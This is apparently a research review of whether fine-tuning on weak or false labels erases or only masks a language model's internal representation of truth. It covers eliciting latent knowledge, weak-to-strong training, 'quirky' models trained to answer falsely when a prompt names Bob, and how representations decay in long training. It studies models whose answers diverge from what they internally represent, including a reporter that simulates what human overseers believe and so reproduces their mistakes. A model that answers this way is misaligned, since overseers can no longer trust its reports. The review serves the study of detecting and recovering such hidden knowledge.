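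Representing the truth may still help a model predict the supervisor's labels. If the supervisor is reliable except that it reverses the label on every statement about medicine, a model that already represents truth can keep using it and add one exception. But if the supervisor labels a statement "true" whenever it cites an official source, the model only has to check for those citations. Both models could fit their labels perfectly, so a low loss does not show whether a model still uses the truth to predict them.

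The mistakes real supervisors make usually depend on what they are labelling. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites earlier work in which BERT, an older language model, performed well despite random label errors but did much worse with realistic errors that depended on the text. Results from randomly flipped labels are therefore an optimistic guide to training on weak labels.

### More than two possible answers

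If a question has K possible answers and errors are spread evenly over the wrong ones, the correct answer remains the most common label until the error rate reaches (K − 1)/K, which is 75% for a four-option question. With four options and 60% of the labels wrong, the correct option still has 40% of the labels, and each wrong option has 20%. But if all the errors fall on the same wrong option, that option has 60% and becomes the most common label.

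Scattered errors can also make a model appear to favor the truth when it is only reproducing frequencies. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters scored the correct solution higher than the wrong one in 87% of comparisons. However, a model that only divides its probability according to frequency would also score the correct solution higher in most comparisons, because each of the many possible wrong solutions gets only a small share of the probability.

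Krestnikov therefore added up the probability of every possible wrong solution. The correct solution had 59% of the total, compared with 50% for a model that only reproduced frequencies. When a single false rule generated all the errors, the correct solution had 49%, so the model showed no preference for it.

Krestnikov then made the choice of wrong solution predictable from one digit in the problem. In models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the correct solution's share fell to between 43% and 45%, compared with 54% to 57% for random errors. He notes that the models may have become less confident in the correct solution without moving towards the false system. He measured only the models' outputs, and the models had no earlier knowledge to lose. The results suggest that predictable errors compete with the truth much more effectively than random ones.

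### Translating the truth or simulating the supervisor

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the same choice between tracking the truth and imitating the supervisor. In its example, a model predicts what a camera in a diamond vault will show. A second component, the reporter, reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People supply the training labels, but they see only the video, so a thief who tampers with the camera can fool them.

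A reporter could learn to be a "direct translator", which converts what the predictor represents into human terms, or a "human simulator", which works out what a person watching the video would believe. Both give the same answer when the person is right, but only the simulator reproduces the label when the person is wrong, so every such mistake favours the simulator.

If people are predictably wrong on 5% of yes-or-no questions, a translator has an average loss of 0.199 per label even with ideally adjusted confidence, while a perfect simulator has none. Over 10,000 labels, the difference is nearly 2,000. A penalty on complexity could still favor the translator, but only if the simulator's extra penalty exceeded that total, which grows as people add more labels of the same quality.

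Christiano and colleagues set human error aside for most of their analysis and asked which reporter would be simpler to learn from perfect labels. The translator seems simpler at first because it needs only a way to find each human concept in the predictor's activations, whereas the simulator needs a model of how people understand the world and draw conclusions.

But the simulator's complexity depends only on the human model, while the translator's can grow with the predictor. Suppose the predictor represents a room in terms of physical fields and the question is how many people are in it. The translator then has to get from fields to atoms to molecules and eventually to people. If the predictor is complex enough, the simulator is simpler than the translator.

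A similar argument applies to computing time. The translator can reuse the predictor's conclusions, while the simulator has to reason from the video each time. This gives the translator an advantage only if the training questions require hard reasoning. If they are easy, the simulator's computing time stays fixed, while the translator takes longer to search a larger predictor. Christiano and colleagues considered the computing-time approach the more hopeful of the two, because someone might be able to design hard enough questions.

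Another proposal was to penalise reporters that work with many predictors, since a simulator needs only the predicted video and so can work with many predictors. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a follow-up to its original report, gives a counterexample in which training could produce a scrambled simulator that works with just one predictor and is still simpler than a translator.

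The reporter can behave this way without any aim of pleasing people. The LessWrong post *clarifying what elk is trying to achieve* explains that the simulator works out an answer as a person would, and that this may be easier to learn than extracting the predictor's answer.

These are arguments about what could happen, but gradient descent may not lead to the simplest solution in any of these senses. Krestnikov tested one version using false rules that required the model to store 1, 4, 16 or 64 constants. If simplicity decided the outcome, the correct solution's share should have risen as the false rule became more complicated, but it was 56%, 52%, 53% and 51%, respectively.

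In the vault example, the predictor still has to predict the video, so information about the theft stays useful even if the reporter doesn't use it. A language model fine-tuned only on a supervisor's answers may have no second task that requires the truth. But it starts with a truth signal, which should make "the truth plus some exceptions" easy to learn. It has probably also learned what people commonly believe, so simulating the supervisor may be just as easy to learn.

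### Fitting every weak label and still learning the truth

A student model that can copy all of its supervisor's mistakes will not necessarily repeat them on new examples. Wu and Sahai (2025) proved this for a simple classifier in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*. Benign overfitting means a model fits all its training labels, including the wrong ones, without losing accuracy on new data.

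The weak teacher learns from a small set of correct labels and then labels a much larger set for the student. Both are linear classifiers with the smallest weights that fit their training labels exactly. As the amount of data grows, the teacher's accuracy on new examples can approach 50% while the student's approaches 100%.

This is possible because the student has more features than training labels. It can fit the wrong labels by making tiny adjustments along a very large number of minor directions. On a new example, these adjustments act like random noise. The truth lies along a prominent direction that all the examples share, so even a faint trace of it in the labels adds up. If λ is the ratio of truth to noise in the student's score, its accuracy on new examples is

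1/2 + arctan(λ)/π

This gives 53% for λ = 0.1, 75% for λ = 1 and 97% for λ = 10.

The theorem needs strong assumptions. It assumes that the features follow a Gaussian distribution, that a few directions vary much more than the others, and that the truth depends only on the sign of one of these prominent directions. The teacher uses a subset of the student's features, in which that direction stands out less. There must also be enough weak labels, but not too many; with too few, the student does no better than chance. When the truth does not align so closely with one prominent direction, Wu and Sahai expect accuracy to settle between chance and perfect accuracy.

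They also expect the student to imitate the teacher's errors in two situations that the theorem does not cover. In one, the teacher's mistaken direction is moderately prominent among the student's features, so the student learns it given enough weak labels. In the other, a student trained by gradient descent has far more weak labels than features and can no longer confine the errors to minor directions. Adding weak labels can therefore help up to a point and then do harm.

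The proof concerns what the student learns to output. It assumes the features stay fixed, so it does not show whether training could erase the truth from them. That assumption is a reasonable approximation when fine-tuning moves a model's weights only slightly, but it becomes less reliable the further they move, so it is a poor guide to long training.

### Correct steps beneath memorised answers

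A small network whose features are free to change can learn to give correct answers before it memorises false labels. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a four-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers, 5% of which had a random wrong sum. Early in training, the model gave the correct first digit of the answer for nearly all the corrupted additions, although it had never seen their correct sums, and it memorised the wrong digits only later.

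The correct digit remained in the model's activations after that. Du and colleagues used a logit lens, which applies the model's final output stage to an earlier layer. On the corrupted additions, the third of the four layers gave the correct digit about 50% of the time and the memorised one about 10%. At the final layer, these figures were roughly 0% and 100%, so a test of that layer alone would have missed the correct digit.

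A second task shows why the correct computation might persist. The model had to answer questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", which require finding the mentor first. When the researchers removed the linear trace of the mentor's identity from the model's activations, the model became worse at reproducing the wrong answers it had memorised, though the effect was smaller than for correct answers. The model therefore relied partly on the correct reasoning to produce the wrong answers, although it could in principle have memorised them by linking each question directly to a name.

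These models were small and most of their labels were correct. The results were similar with 2% and 10% noise, but Du and colleagues expect the general rule to break down at some higher noise level.

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, used much more label noise, with wrong labels on up to 80% of the training examples. Their two-layer networks learned addition modulo 113, in which sums start again from 0 after 112, so there are 113 possible answers. At 80% noise, the correct answer still has 20% of the labels, while each wrong answer has about 0.7% on average. The correct answer is 28 times as common as the average wrong one, so the labels still give the networks a strong reason to learn the rule.

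After 200,000 passes over the training set, memorised labels heavily corrupted the networks' raw output. Networks that learn this kind of addition develop weights that rise and fall like waves across the numbers. Liu and Lu kept only the strongest wave in each hidden neuron and discarded the rest. The filtered network answered new problems almost perfectly, so the original network had learned the rule even though memorised errors masked it. The discarded parts retained most of those errors.

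This is good evidence that masking can last through very long training, but reading out the rule relied on existing mathematical knowledge of what a network's solution to modular addition can look like. No comparable formula exists for facts about history or medicine. Liu and Lu also tried a general method that separated whole neurons into a rule-following group and a memorising group, but it improved accuracy much less because both functions were spread across the same neurons.

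In Du and colleagues' experiments, networks learned the rule before they memorised the errors, while Liu and Lu's networks fitted wrong labels slightly faster than correct ones from the start. Liu and Lu also saw this on images of handwritten digits. They attribute it to updating on the entire training set at once, which can give each wrong label a larger influence on the weights. Stopping training early therefore doesn't reliably prevent a network from learning errors.

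### Why truth directions form and what false text may do to them

Both experiments kept some correct labels, so learning the correct rule always helped the networks fit their training data. Training only on falsehoods could remove that benefit, depending on why language models develop a general truth direction. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the direction forms because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A model that detects one falsehood can then better predict the text that follows.

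Annotators marked events in 2,913 news articles as having happened or not, and about 2.1% of the events counted as false. Two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as they would have been if falsehoods were scattered at random. This clustering is real but weak, and it was measured in news rather than the full range of text that models learn from.

To calculate the benefit, the researchers imagined short texts that each make two claims. With probability ρ both are correct, and otherwise both are random. If there are very many possible claims, knowing which kind of text it is reduces the loss on the second claim by

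H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

The saving is one bit when half the texts are true and 0.08 bits when 99% are true. It is zero when all are true or all are false, because the model then has nothing to distinguish.

Small transformers trained on such texts learned in two stages. With 99% true texts, they memorised the facts within 1,000 updates, but a probe could separate true from false texts only after about 7,500. The separation arose because the model compared the claim in the text with the one it had memorised. A mismatch made the model less confident about the next claim. The truth direction still appeared when 99.9% of the texts were true, but not when all of them were.

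Llama-3-8B, a large pretrained model, behaved as the theory predicts. Ravfogel and colleagues found that it gave the correct completion of a factual sentence about 4.5 times as much probability after two true sentences as after two false ones. After false sentences, shifting the model's activations towards the true side of the truth direction tended to raise that probability again. This supports the idea that the model uses the direction to estimate how reliable a text is, although other mechanisms could have created the direction.

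The theory seems to imply that the mix of training text matters more than the number of falsehoods. A model that sees both reliable and unreliable text still benefits from telling them apart. If every text is false, that benefit disappears. It may also disappear when each example is only a question and a one-word answer, because the model has no later claim to predict. Both conditions are common in experiments on false labels. Adding ordinary text to the training data might help preserve the direction.

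In these experiments, the "true" claim about a subject is the one that appears most often in training. If the same falsehood appears often enough, a model might store it as the fact and compare later text with it. The truth direction would then still work, but it would give the wrong result on that fact.

The zero benefit at ρ = 0 means that the loss no longer favours keeping a truth direction, but it doesn't imply any pressure to remove one. An existing direction could survive unused for a long time, unless learning the new answers disturbs it or slower effects such as random drift in the weights wear it away.

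## What survives ordinary fine-tuning on weak or false labels?

A short round of fine-tuning on weak labels can make the correct answers easier to read from a model's activations, even while the model copies some of its supervisor's mistakes. The first evidence came from the December 2023 study by Burns and colleagues that introduced weak-to-strong training. Later experiments with deliberately false labels mostly agree, but the training was short, and in nearly all of them the model still had some use for information about the truth.

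### Weak labels that made the truth easier to read

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family. The largest took about ten million times as much computing power to pretrain as the smallest. The tasks were chess puzzles, 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions, and reward modelling, which means predicting which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer.

For the language questions, they fine-tuned a small model on correct labels for half of each dataset, then used its predictions on the other half as weak labels to train a larger model, the student.

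Students almost always did better than their supervisors. GPT-4 reached a PGR of roughly 0.5 on language questions, but PGR was lower on the other tasks. In reward modelling it was usually about 0.1. On chess puzzles it was close to 0 with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes above 0.4 when the supervisor was only a little smaller than the student.

The researchers also fitted linear probes to the last layer's output activations, which the model then turns into an answer, and averaged the results over some of the language datasets.

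| Procedure | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe fitted with correct labels on the original model | 72% |
| Fine-tuning on weak labels, then a probe fitted with correct labels | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on correct labels | 82% |

Fine-tuning on weak labels therefore closed 60% of the gap between the original probe and full training on correct labels. The probe also did noticeably better than the answers of the student it was reading. The student contained information about the correct answers that its own answers did not reflect, which is a mild form of masking.

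One likely reason is that weak labels are right more often than wrong. The correct labels push the model's weights in a consistent direction, which can strengthen the features that a probe uses. However, the probes read only the last layer, so the information may already have been in earlier layers, and fine-tuning may just have carried it forward. Each probe was also fitted to the correct answers for one task, so the result is weak evidence about the general truth direction.

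Burns and colleagues compare this to a finding by Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) about image models trained on misleading cues. If most water birds in the training photographs appear over water, a network might learn to classify birds by the background and mislabel land birds over water. Yet the activations that reach its last layer can still represent the bird itself very well. Retraining only that layer, on photographs where bird and background don't always go together, makes the network rely on the bird instead. The retrained layer is in effect a refit probe, and fitting it requires some correctly labelled examples in which the cue is misleading.

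### Accuracy that rises and then falls

With unlimited data, a student that fits weak labels perfectly would copy its supervisor exactly and have a PGR of zero. Burns and colleagues saw signs of this in much shorter training. When the supervisor was only slightly weaker than the student, the student's accuracy, measured against the correct labels, usually kept rising. When the gap was large, accuracy often rose, then began to fall well before the end of the first pass over the data. Since the student had not yet seen any example twice, it must have been learning the kinds of mistakes its supervisor makes rather than memorising individual wrong labels.

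Choosing the checkpoint with the best true accuracy, instead of the final one, raised PGR by about 15 percentage points on language questions and about 5 in reward modelling. Choosing this way requires correct labels, which a real weak supervisor would not have. Stopping when the student best matched held-out weak labels was still about 10 points worse than the best checkpoint on language questions. On chess puzzles, some students with much weaker supervisors ended up less accurate than the same model without fine-tuning.

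Burns and colleagues report falling accuracy only for the students' answers. They give one figure for the probe's accuracy under each procedure, so it's unclear whether the truth signal grew, held steady or shrank while the answers got worse.

Theory suggests some reasons for the early rise. In a simplified network with plenty of data, *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves that a student stopped early fits all the correctly labelled training examples and none of the wrongly labelled ones. If there are only two possible labels, the student therefore gives the right answer on every training example. A student trained until it fits every label can have either low or high error on new examples.

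Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, derived a condition for when weak labels pull a student towards the truth. Let w be the student's weights, v* the weights that give correct answers, and L the loss on weak labels. If the student starts close enough to v*, then

⟨∇L(w), w − v*⟩ ≥ μ‖w − v*‖² − φ‖w − v*‖

The left side is positive when a small step that reduces the loss also brings the student closer to v*. On the right, φ is a bound on the supervisor's bias and μ reflects how steeply the loss rises around the truth. The right side is positive as long as the student is further than φ/μ from v*, so weak labels help until the student gets within that distance. Halving the supervisor's bias halves the distance.

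Within a distance φ/μ of v*, the inequality no longer guarantees progress. A supervisor close enough to v* for the inequality to apply must lie within that distance, because the loss on the supervisor's own labels has zero slope at the supervisor. The inequality therefore allows a student to improve at first and later become a copy of its supervisor.

In this model, a student that starts from random weights learns nothing useful even from correct labels, so the good starting point has to come from pretraining. Yao and colleagues tested this on hundreds of pretraining checkpoints from two open model families, Pythia and OLMo. Students outperformed their supervisors only after a certain amount of pretraining, and their success correlated with how well a straight line through activation space could represent high-level concepts. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and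 Hassani, 2025) reaches a compatible result in another simple model, where the student learns easy features from its teacher and relies on its pretraining for hard ones. On both accounts, the truth signal is mostly present before training on weak labels begins.

### Which mistakes a student copies

Students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some mistakes. For example, if a supervisor is right on 70% of questions and the student agrees with it on 80%, the student repeats the supervisor's mistakes on at least 10% of all questions.

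Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues suggest that the errors of smaller models may be hard for pretrained models to fit, at least with limited data. In their early tests with artificial errors, students also generalised better when the errors were harder to imitate.

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) gives a geometric account of why a student model inherits some of its supervisor's errors and not others. It considers a student that can express only certain patterns and therefore inherits only the part of the supervisor's error that fits them. Suppose the supervisor's error has a part of size 3 that the student can express and a part of size 4 that it cannot. The supervisor's squared error is 9 + 16 = 25, but the student inherits only 9. If the sizes were swapped, the supervisor would be just as accurate,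 but the student would inherit 16. A supervisor's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to what its student will learn. This account doesn't explain why larger students copy fewer mistakes, since a larger model can usually express more patterns.

Burns and colleagues reduced copying by adding a loss term that rewards the student for confident predictions, even when they contradict the weak labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised median PGR on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. The students improved mainly by copying fewer mistakes. They also overfit less. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, using correct labels instead of weak ones to decide when to stop training raised PGR by about 15 points without the extra term, but only about 5 with it.

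The extra term contains no information about which answers are correct, so the improvement must have come from knowledge the student already had or from patterns it could find in the weak labels. The method did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning for smaller students and did not help on every dataset.

Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, got a similarly large improvement by removing doubtful labels. They trained Llama 3 70B on answers to school mathematics problems written by the smaller Llama 3 8B Instruct. Training on all the answers gave a PGR of 7%. Keeping only the problems that the smaller model answered consistently over ten attempts raised it to 99%.

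The change was smaller than these percentages suggest. The student's accuracy rose from 75.2% to 80.3%, and the figures imply a gap of only about 5.6 percentage points between supervisor and ceiling. Shi and colleagues attribute the improvement to less overfitting, but the filter also changed which problems the student saw. When the filter was too strict, it removed so many hard problems that students got worse. Since the improved student started again from the pretrained model, the experiment doesn't show whether the original student could have recovered.

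*Trust Functions* (2026) describes a persistent gap between students trained on weak labels and models trained on correct ones. To address this, it uses internal activations to decide which weak labels to trust, which only works if the activations keep their information about the truth.

### Models that answer falsely only for Bob

Weak supervisors make uncontrolled mistakes, so it is hard to tell exactly what a student has learned from them. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) controlled the mistakes by fine-tuning models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a false rule when it contained the name Bob.

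The false rules were meant to resemble plausible errors. Under Bob's rule for addition, a sum is correct only if its first digit is one too high. Under his rule for hemispheres, a city is in the Northern Hemisphere if it is east of Greenwich. The researchers trained eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of twelve tasks, producing 96 "quirky" models.

They then fitted probes on Alice's prompts and applied them to Bob's. They scored each probe by how much of the gap between a floor and a ceiling AUROC it closed. The floor came from a probe fitted to Bob's false labels, and the ceiling came from a probe fitted to correct labels on Alice's prompts. The best method closed 89% of the gap. In a harder test, they fitted the probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied them to the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best method still closed 75% of the gap,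 with an AUROC of 0.79 against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

Most of the remaining shortfall came from moving the probe between contexts. When the researchers fitted a probe directly on Bob's prompts with correct labels, it reached an AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.867 for Alice's. The truth was therefore almost as linearly readable in Bob's contexts, where the models answered falsely, as in Alice's.

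A probe fitted on Alice's prompts could be tracking either the truth or the model's answer, as in Jayabahu's game of allies and rivals. In the quirky models, probes on middle layers usually tracked the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes tracked the model's answer. Probes fitted to Bob's labels on Bob's prompts also tended to predict Bob's labels on Alice's prompts. The activations evidently contained both the true answer and Bob's false one, whichever name was in the prompt.

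This is an easier test than training on labels that are wrong everywhere. Losing the truth signal would raise the loss on every example with Alice's name, so training helps preserve it. For some tasks, word order also protects it. The addition prompts put the name last, as in "23 + 45 = 68. Bob:". A language model computes each token's activations from that token and the ones before it, so the activations for the sum are identical whether Alice's or Bob's name follows. Fine-tuning can't remove information there for Bob without removing it for Alice too.

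Labels that are wrong everywhere offer no such protection. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that a model might always rely on a process that doesn't track the truth, but their experiment doesn't cover this case. Real weak labels fall in between. A weak supervisor is usually right on easy questions, which rewards the student for keeping track of the truth, but no name in the prompt marks the questions the supervisor gets wrong.

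### Base models and their assistants

Fine-tuning might damage the truth signal even if the labels are good. Ordinary post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, is one way to check this because most of its examples are meant to be correct.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared the base version of Llama-3.1-8B with two post-trained versions. They computed a truth direction in each model from the difference in average activations between true and false statements, as Marks and Tegmark had, and found that the directions were very similar. They also fitted a probe on the base model and tested it, without refitting, on the final assistant, using topics not used to fit it. Depending on the topic, its accuracy was between 2.3 percentage points lower and 3.8 points higher than that of a probe fitted on the assistant.

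Adding the base model's truth direction to the assistant's activations also changed its answers about as effectively as adding the assistant's own truth direction. Results on Mistral-7B were similar. But the direction associated with refusing harmful requests changed considerably, so post-training can move a direction when it teaches the model a new behaviour.

These results have the same ambiguity as the probes on Alice's prompts, because the researchers read the activations at the last token, just before the model wrote "TRUE" or "FALSE".

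Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found cases where answers and activations clearly differed. He tested six base models and their post-trained versions on pairs of true and false statements. One set contained negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", and another covered diverse facts. He fitted probes separately on each version of each model. The table shows some of his results, converted to AUROC.

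| Statements and model | Probe before | Probe after | Answers before | Answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated, OLMo 2 7B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Negated, Apertus 1.5 8B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Diverse facts, OLMo 2 7B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Diverse facts, Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Diverse facts, OLMo 3 7B Think | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.83 |

The base version of Apertus ranked false negated statements above true ones, although a probe could separate them perfectly. Post-training corrected the model's answers, and the probe still separated the statements perfectly. This change is in the opposite direction to masking, but it shows that fine-tuning can turn false answers into true ones, and presumably the reverse, without much change in how well a refit probe separates true statements from false ones.

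Fine-tuning did change part of the representation, though, bringing the direction for simple statements closer to a general truth direction. Laubrock also fitted a probe on simple statements without negation and tested it on negated ones. In the base models, the probe tended to score false negated statements above true ones, with an AUROC of 0.18 in OLMo 2 and 0.16 in Apertus. After supervised fine-tuning, a probe fitted the same way reached 0.69 and 0.98.

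To find where this happened, Laubrock copied activations for the words of the statement from the fine-tuned OLMo 2 into the base model at layer 12 of 32. This patch alone transferred 82% of the improvement in its answers. In Apertus, the same kind of patch transferred at most 23%, and most of the improvement came from activations for tokens after the statement.

OLMo 3 is the exception on diverse facts, because its answers and its probe both got worse. Qwen3-8B also declined on both measures, but by less than half as much. These losses are small, but the training was not designed to teach falsehoods.

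The loss may also be confined to the last token of the prompt, the only position Laubrock's truth probes read. When he asked the same models whether people or AI systems had written various German texts, he fitted probes both at the last token and at the words of the text. Frozen probes at the words of the text transferred well between the base and post-trained models, but at the last token even refit probes got worse on at least one type of text in four of the six model families.

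### Training on labels that carry no information

Laubrock then tested labels that give no clue to the correct answer. He fine-tuned the base version of OLMo 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary conversations and added 1,994 questions about whether a news text was written by a person or an AI. The questions had correct labels in some runs, random labels in others, and labels that followed a stereotype in a third set. For the stereotype labels, he marked the more formal half of the texts by each kind of author as AI-written, so half of these labels were wrong.

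With about half of their labels wrong, the random and stereotyped runs gave the model nothing to gain from tracking who wrote a text.

After fine-tuning on correct labels, the model's answers separated the two kinds of news text almost perfectly. With random or stereotyped labels, they stayed close to chance (AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.53). In every case, though, refit probes detected authorship about as well as before. On short chat messages, a probe scored 0.84 on the base model and between 0.82 and 0.85 on the fine-tuned ones. On newspaper texts, the probes stayed at about 0.98 or above.

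Frozen probes worked on the fine-tuned models with almost no loss when applied at the words of the text. They did worse at the last token, especially in later layers, even when the models had been trained on random labels. Refit probes still worked there, so fine-tuning seems to have rotated the representation close to the answer while changing the model's representation of the text very little.

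Correct labels in one area can also cause masking in another. The model trained on correctly labelled news ranked the chat messages backwards, with an AUROC of 0.34, although a probe could still separate them. The model had learned to rely on features that mark AI-written news but point the wrong way for chats.

This is the most direct evidence here that a truth signal can survive when the labels no longer reward it. But authorship is an unusually favourable case, because the evidence is in the text itself. Simple classifiers using only word frequencies separated the texts as well as the probes did. To lose this information, a model would have to stop representing ordinary features of the words it reads. A fact that a model has to recall from its weights could be easier to lose.

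### How short these runs were

Training on weak or false labels was short in these experiments. Burns and colleagues made two passes over the data for language questions, one for reward modelling and five for chess. With 50,000 puzzles and 32 per update, the chess runs took about 7,800 updates. Laubrock made one pass over roughly 22,000 examples and had manipulated the labels of fewer than a tenth of them. By comparison, Liu and Lu's small networks made 200,000 passes over their training set.

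Ordinary post-training can be much larger, as in OLMo 2's supervised fine-tuning on about 940,000 conversations. The score of its probe for diverse facts fell only from 0.94 to 0.93, so a large amount of fine-tuning evidently does not destroy the truth signal by itself. But those conversations were mostly meant to give good answers, so this result doesn't show what the same amount of training on false labels would do.

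The kind of weight update also matters. Laubrock's training study and most of the quirky models used LoRA. When Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights instead, the best probe's recovery on Bob's hard questions fell from 76% to 69%. They had trained the probe on Alice's easy questions, so the drop could reflect rotation of the representation as well as lost information.

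## What happens when supervised training continues long after the answers have changed?

Training can stop a model from using a representation and, if it continues long enough, destroy the representation itself. The clearest evidence comes from *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, in which Luo, Lee, Saxe and Sclocchi separately tracked the outputs and activations of small transformers over up to ten million updates. The training data omitted some of what the models had learned but never contradicted it, so it's uncertain how far the results apply to false labels.

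### A grammar with half its rules removed

The models learned an artificial language called the Random Hierarchy Model. Each sequence starts from one hidden symbol, which expands into a pair of symbols. Each of those expands into another pair, and so on, until the fourth expansion produces 16 visible tokens. Every level has 24 symbols, and in the main experiment each symbol had six possible pairs, which work like synonyms. No pair stands for two symbols, so a model that knows the rules can work out the hidden symbols from the tokens. The grammar allows about 11 trillion sequences, far too many to memorise.

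Luo and colleagues trained transformers with 12.6 million parameters on this language for a million steps. They then deleted three of the six pairs for every symbol and continued training on sequences that used only the other three. A model could now lower its loss by never producing a deleted pair.

To measure the output, the researchers had each model write sequences and counted how often it used a deleted rule. The rate fell quickly from 50% to almost zero. To measure representation, they replaced one pair in a sequence with a deleted synonym and measured the similarity of the model's activations before and after. A similarity near 1 means the model treats the two pairs as equivalent.

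The similarity stayed close to 1 long after the models stopped outputting the deleted rules. It fell only after orders of magnitude more training, towards the level produced by swapping in a symbol with a different meaning. At about the same time, the models became worse at predicting what follows a text containing deleted rules.

Linear probes for the hidden symbols also failed at this late stage, but that doesn't prove the model had erased them. At each checkpoint, the researchers fitted the probes on sequences with kept rules and tested them on sequences with deleted rules. Low accuracy therefore means that the model no longer represents the symbols the same way in both kinds of sequence. A probe fitted on sequences with deleted rules might still have found the symbols along another direction.

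Relearning provides stronger evidence of loss. The researchers retrained models from different points in the fine-tuning on the full grammar. When retraining started after the output had changed but before the representations had, the models recovered the rules at the upper three levels much faster than a new model could learn them. From the latest checkpoint, they recovered only the top level's rules faster than a new model. However, relearning had already begun to slow while the probes were still accurate, because the models had been making the deleted rules less and less probable and needed extra steps to undo that. These relearning times come from a single random seed.

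### Steady gradients and random noise

Luo and colleagues attribute the delay to the difference between a steady push on the weights and random noise. Each update uses a small random batch of examples, so its gradient differs from the average over all the data. When training on the reduced grammar begins, the average gradient pushes the model steadily away from the deleted rules. Once the model has adapted, the average is close to zero, but individual batches still move the weights randomly.

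They used Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its size. As a result, every step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate, η, however large the gradient is. If the gradient always has the same sign, the distance after t steps is

d = ηt

If the sign is random, most of the movement cancels out. Each step adds η² to the variance of the weight's position, so the variance after t steps is η²t and the typical distance is its square root:

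d = η√t

Solving for t shows that moving a weight by a distance d takes d/η steps when the gradient is steady and d²/η² steps when it is noise. The table shows the difference for an illustrative distance of 0.01.

| Learning rate | Steps with a steady gradient | Steps with noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.00001 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

If steady gradients suppress the output and noise erodes the representations, then with a tenfold lower learning rate, suppression should take 10 times as long and the loss of representations 100 times as long. Luo and colleagues tested this with three learning rates spanning a factor of ten. The output curves coincided when plotted against steps multiplied by the learning rate, and the representation curves coincided when plotted against steps multiplied by the square of the learning rate. Late in training, the weights' distance from their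 original values also grew roughly as the square root of training time.

The researchers then tested whether continued pressure against the deleted rules was eroding the representations. They changed the loss to ignore any wrong token whose probability had fallen below about one three-thousandth of the most probable token's. This removed the average push against tokens the model had already suppressed. The rate of deleted rules stopped falling at a small value, but the representations decayed on the same schedule as before, so noise in the updates was enough to erode them.

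*Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) supports part of this account. They trained small models on English and then on Spanish until the models reached a fixed loss. At low learning rates, the number of steps needed was inversely proportional to the rate, as with a steady gradient. Lower rates also caused less forgetting of English, despite the extra steps. The noise formula predicts this reduction too. If ηt is fixed at a total T, the random movement is η√t = √(ηT), so a tenfold lower rate reduces it by a factor of about 3.2. But Marek and colleagues measured how well the models predicted English text, which doesn't show what happened to the models' representations.

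### Weight decay and a pull towards the original weights

If drift in the weights causes the loss, keeping the weights near their original values should prevent it. Luo and colleagues tried adding a pull that moves each weight θ back towards its pretrained value θ₀ at every step:

θ ← θ + ηλ(θ₀ − θ)

The constant λ sets the strength of the pull toward θ₀. For random steps of size η, the typical distance from θ₀ stops growing at about √(η/2λ). With a learning rate η of 0.0001 and λ = 0.1, that distance is 0.022, which random steps without the pull would reach after 50,000 steps. In the experiments, a strong enough pull kept probe accuracy close to perfect for the whole run, while the weakest pull only delayed its decline.

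Ordinary weight decay had the opposite effect. It multiplies every weight by (1 − ηλ) at each step, which pulls the weights towards zero and away from their pretrained values. Acting alone, it shrinks a weight to 37% of its original size after 1/(ηλ) steps. When this took less time than noise needed to erode the representations, the representations disappeared sooner. Neither method changed how quickly the models stopped producing the deleted rules, so the difference cannot be detected from the answers.

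With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay coefficient (λ) of 0.1, weight decay alone takes a million steps to shrink a weight to about 37% of its original value. Over 5,000 steps, it removes only about 0.5%, so it should matter little in a short run.

### From the grammar to English and French

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 34-million-parameter model. They trained it on documents that switched between English and French at random, then fine-tuned it on English only. It stopped writing French long before step 100, but its representations of French began to deteriorate only after about step 100, when its activations for French sentences started to resemble those for the same sentences with their words shuffled.

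Before that point, the model recovered its French almost immediately when training on both languages resumed. After 1,000 steps of English, it needed almost as much training as a model that had never been trained on French. The pattern was similar when the researchers removed English instead, and when they replaced French with Turkish.

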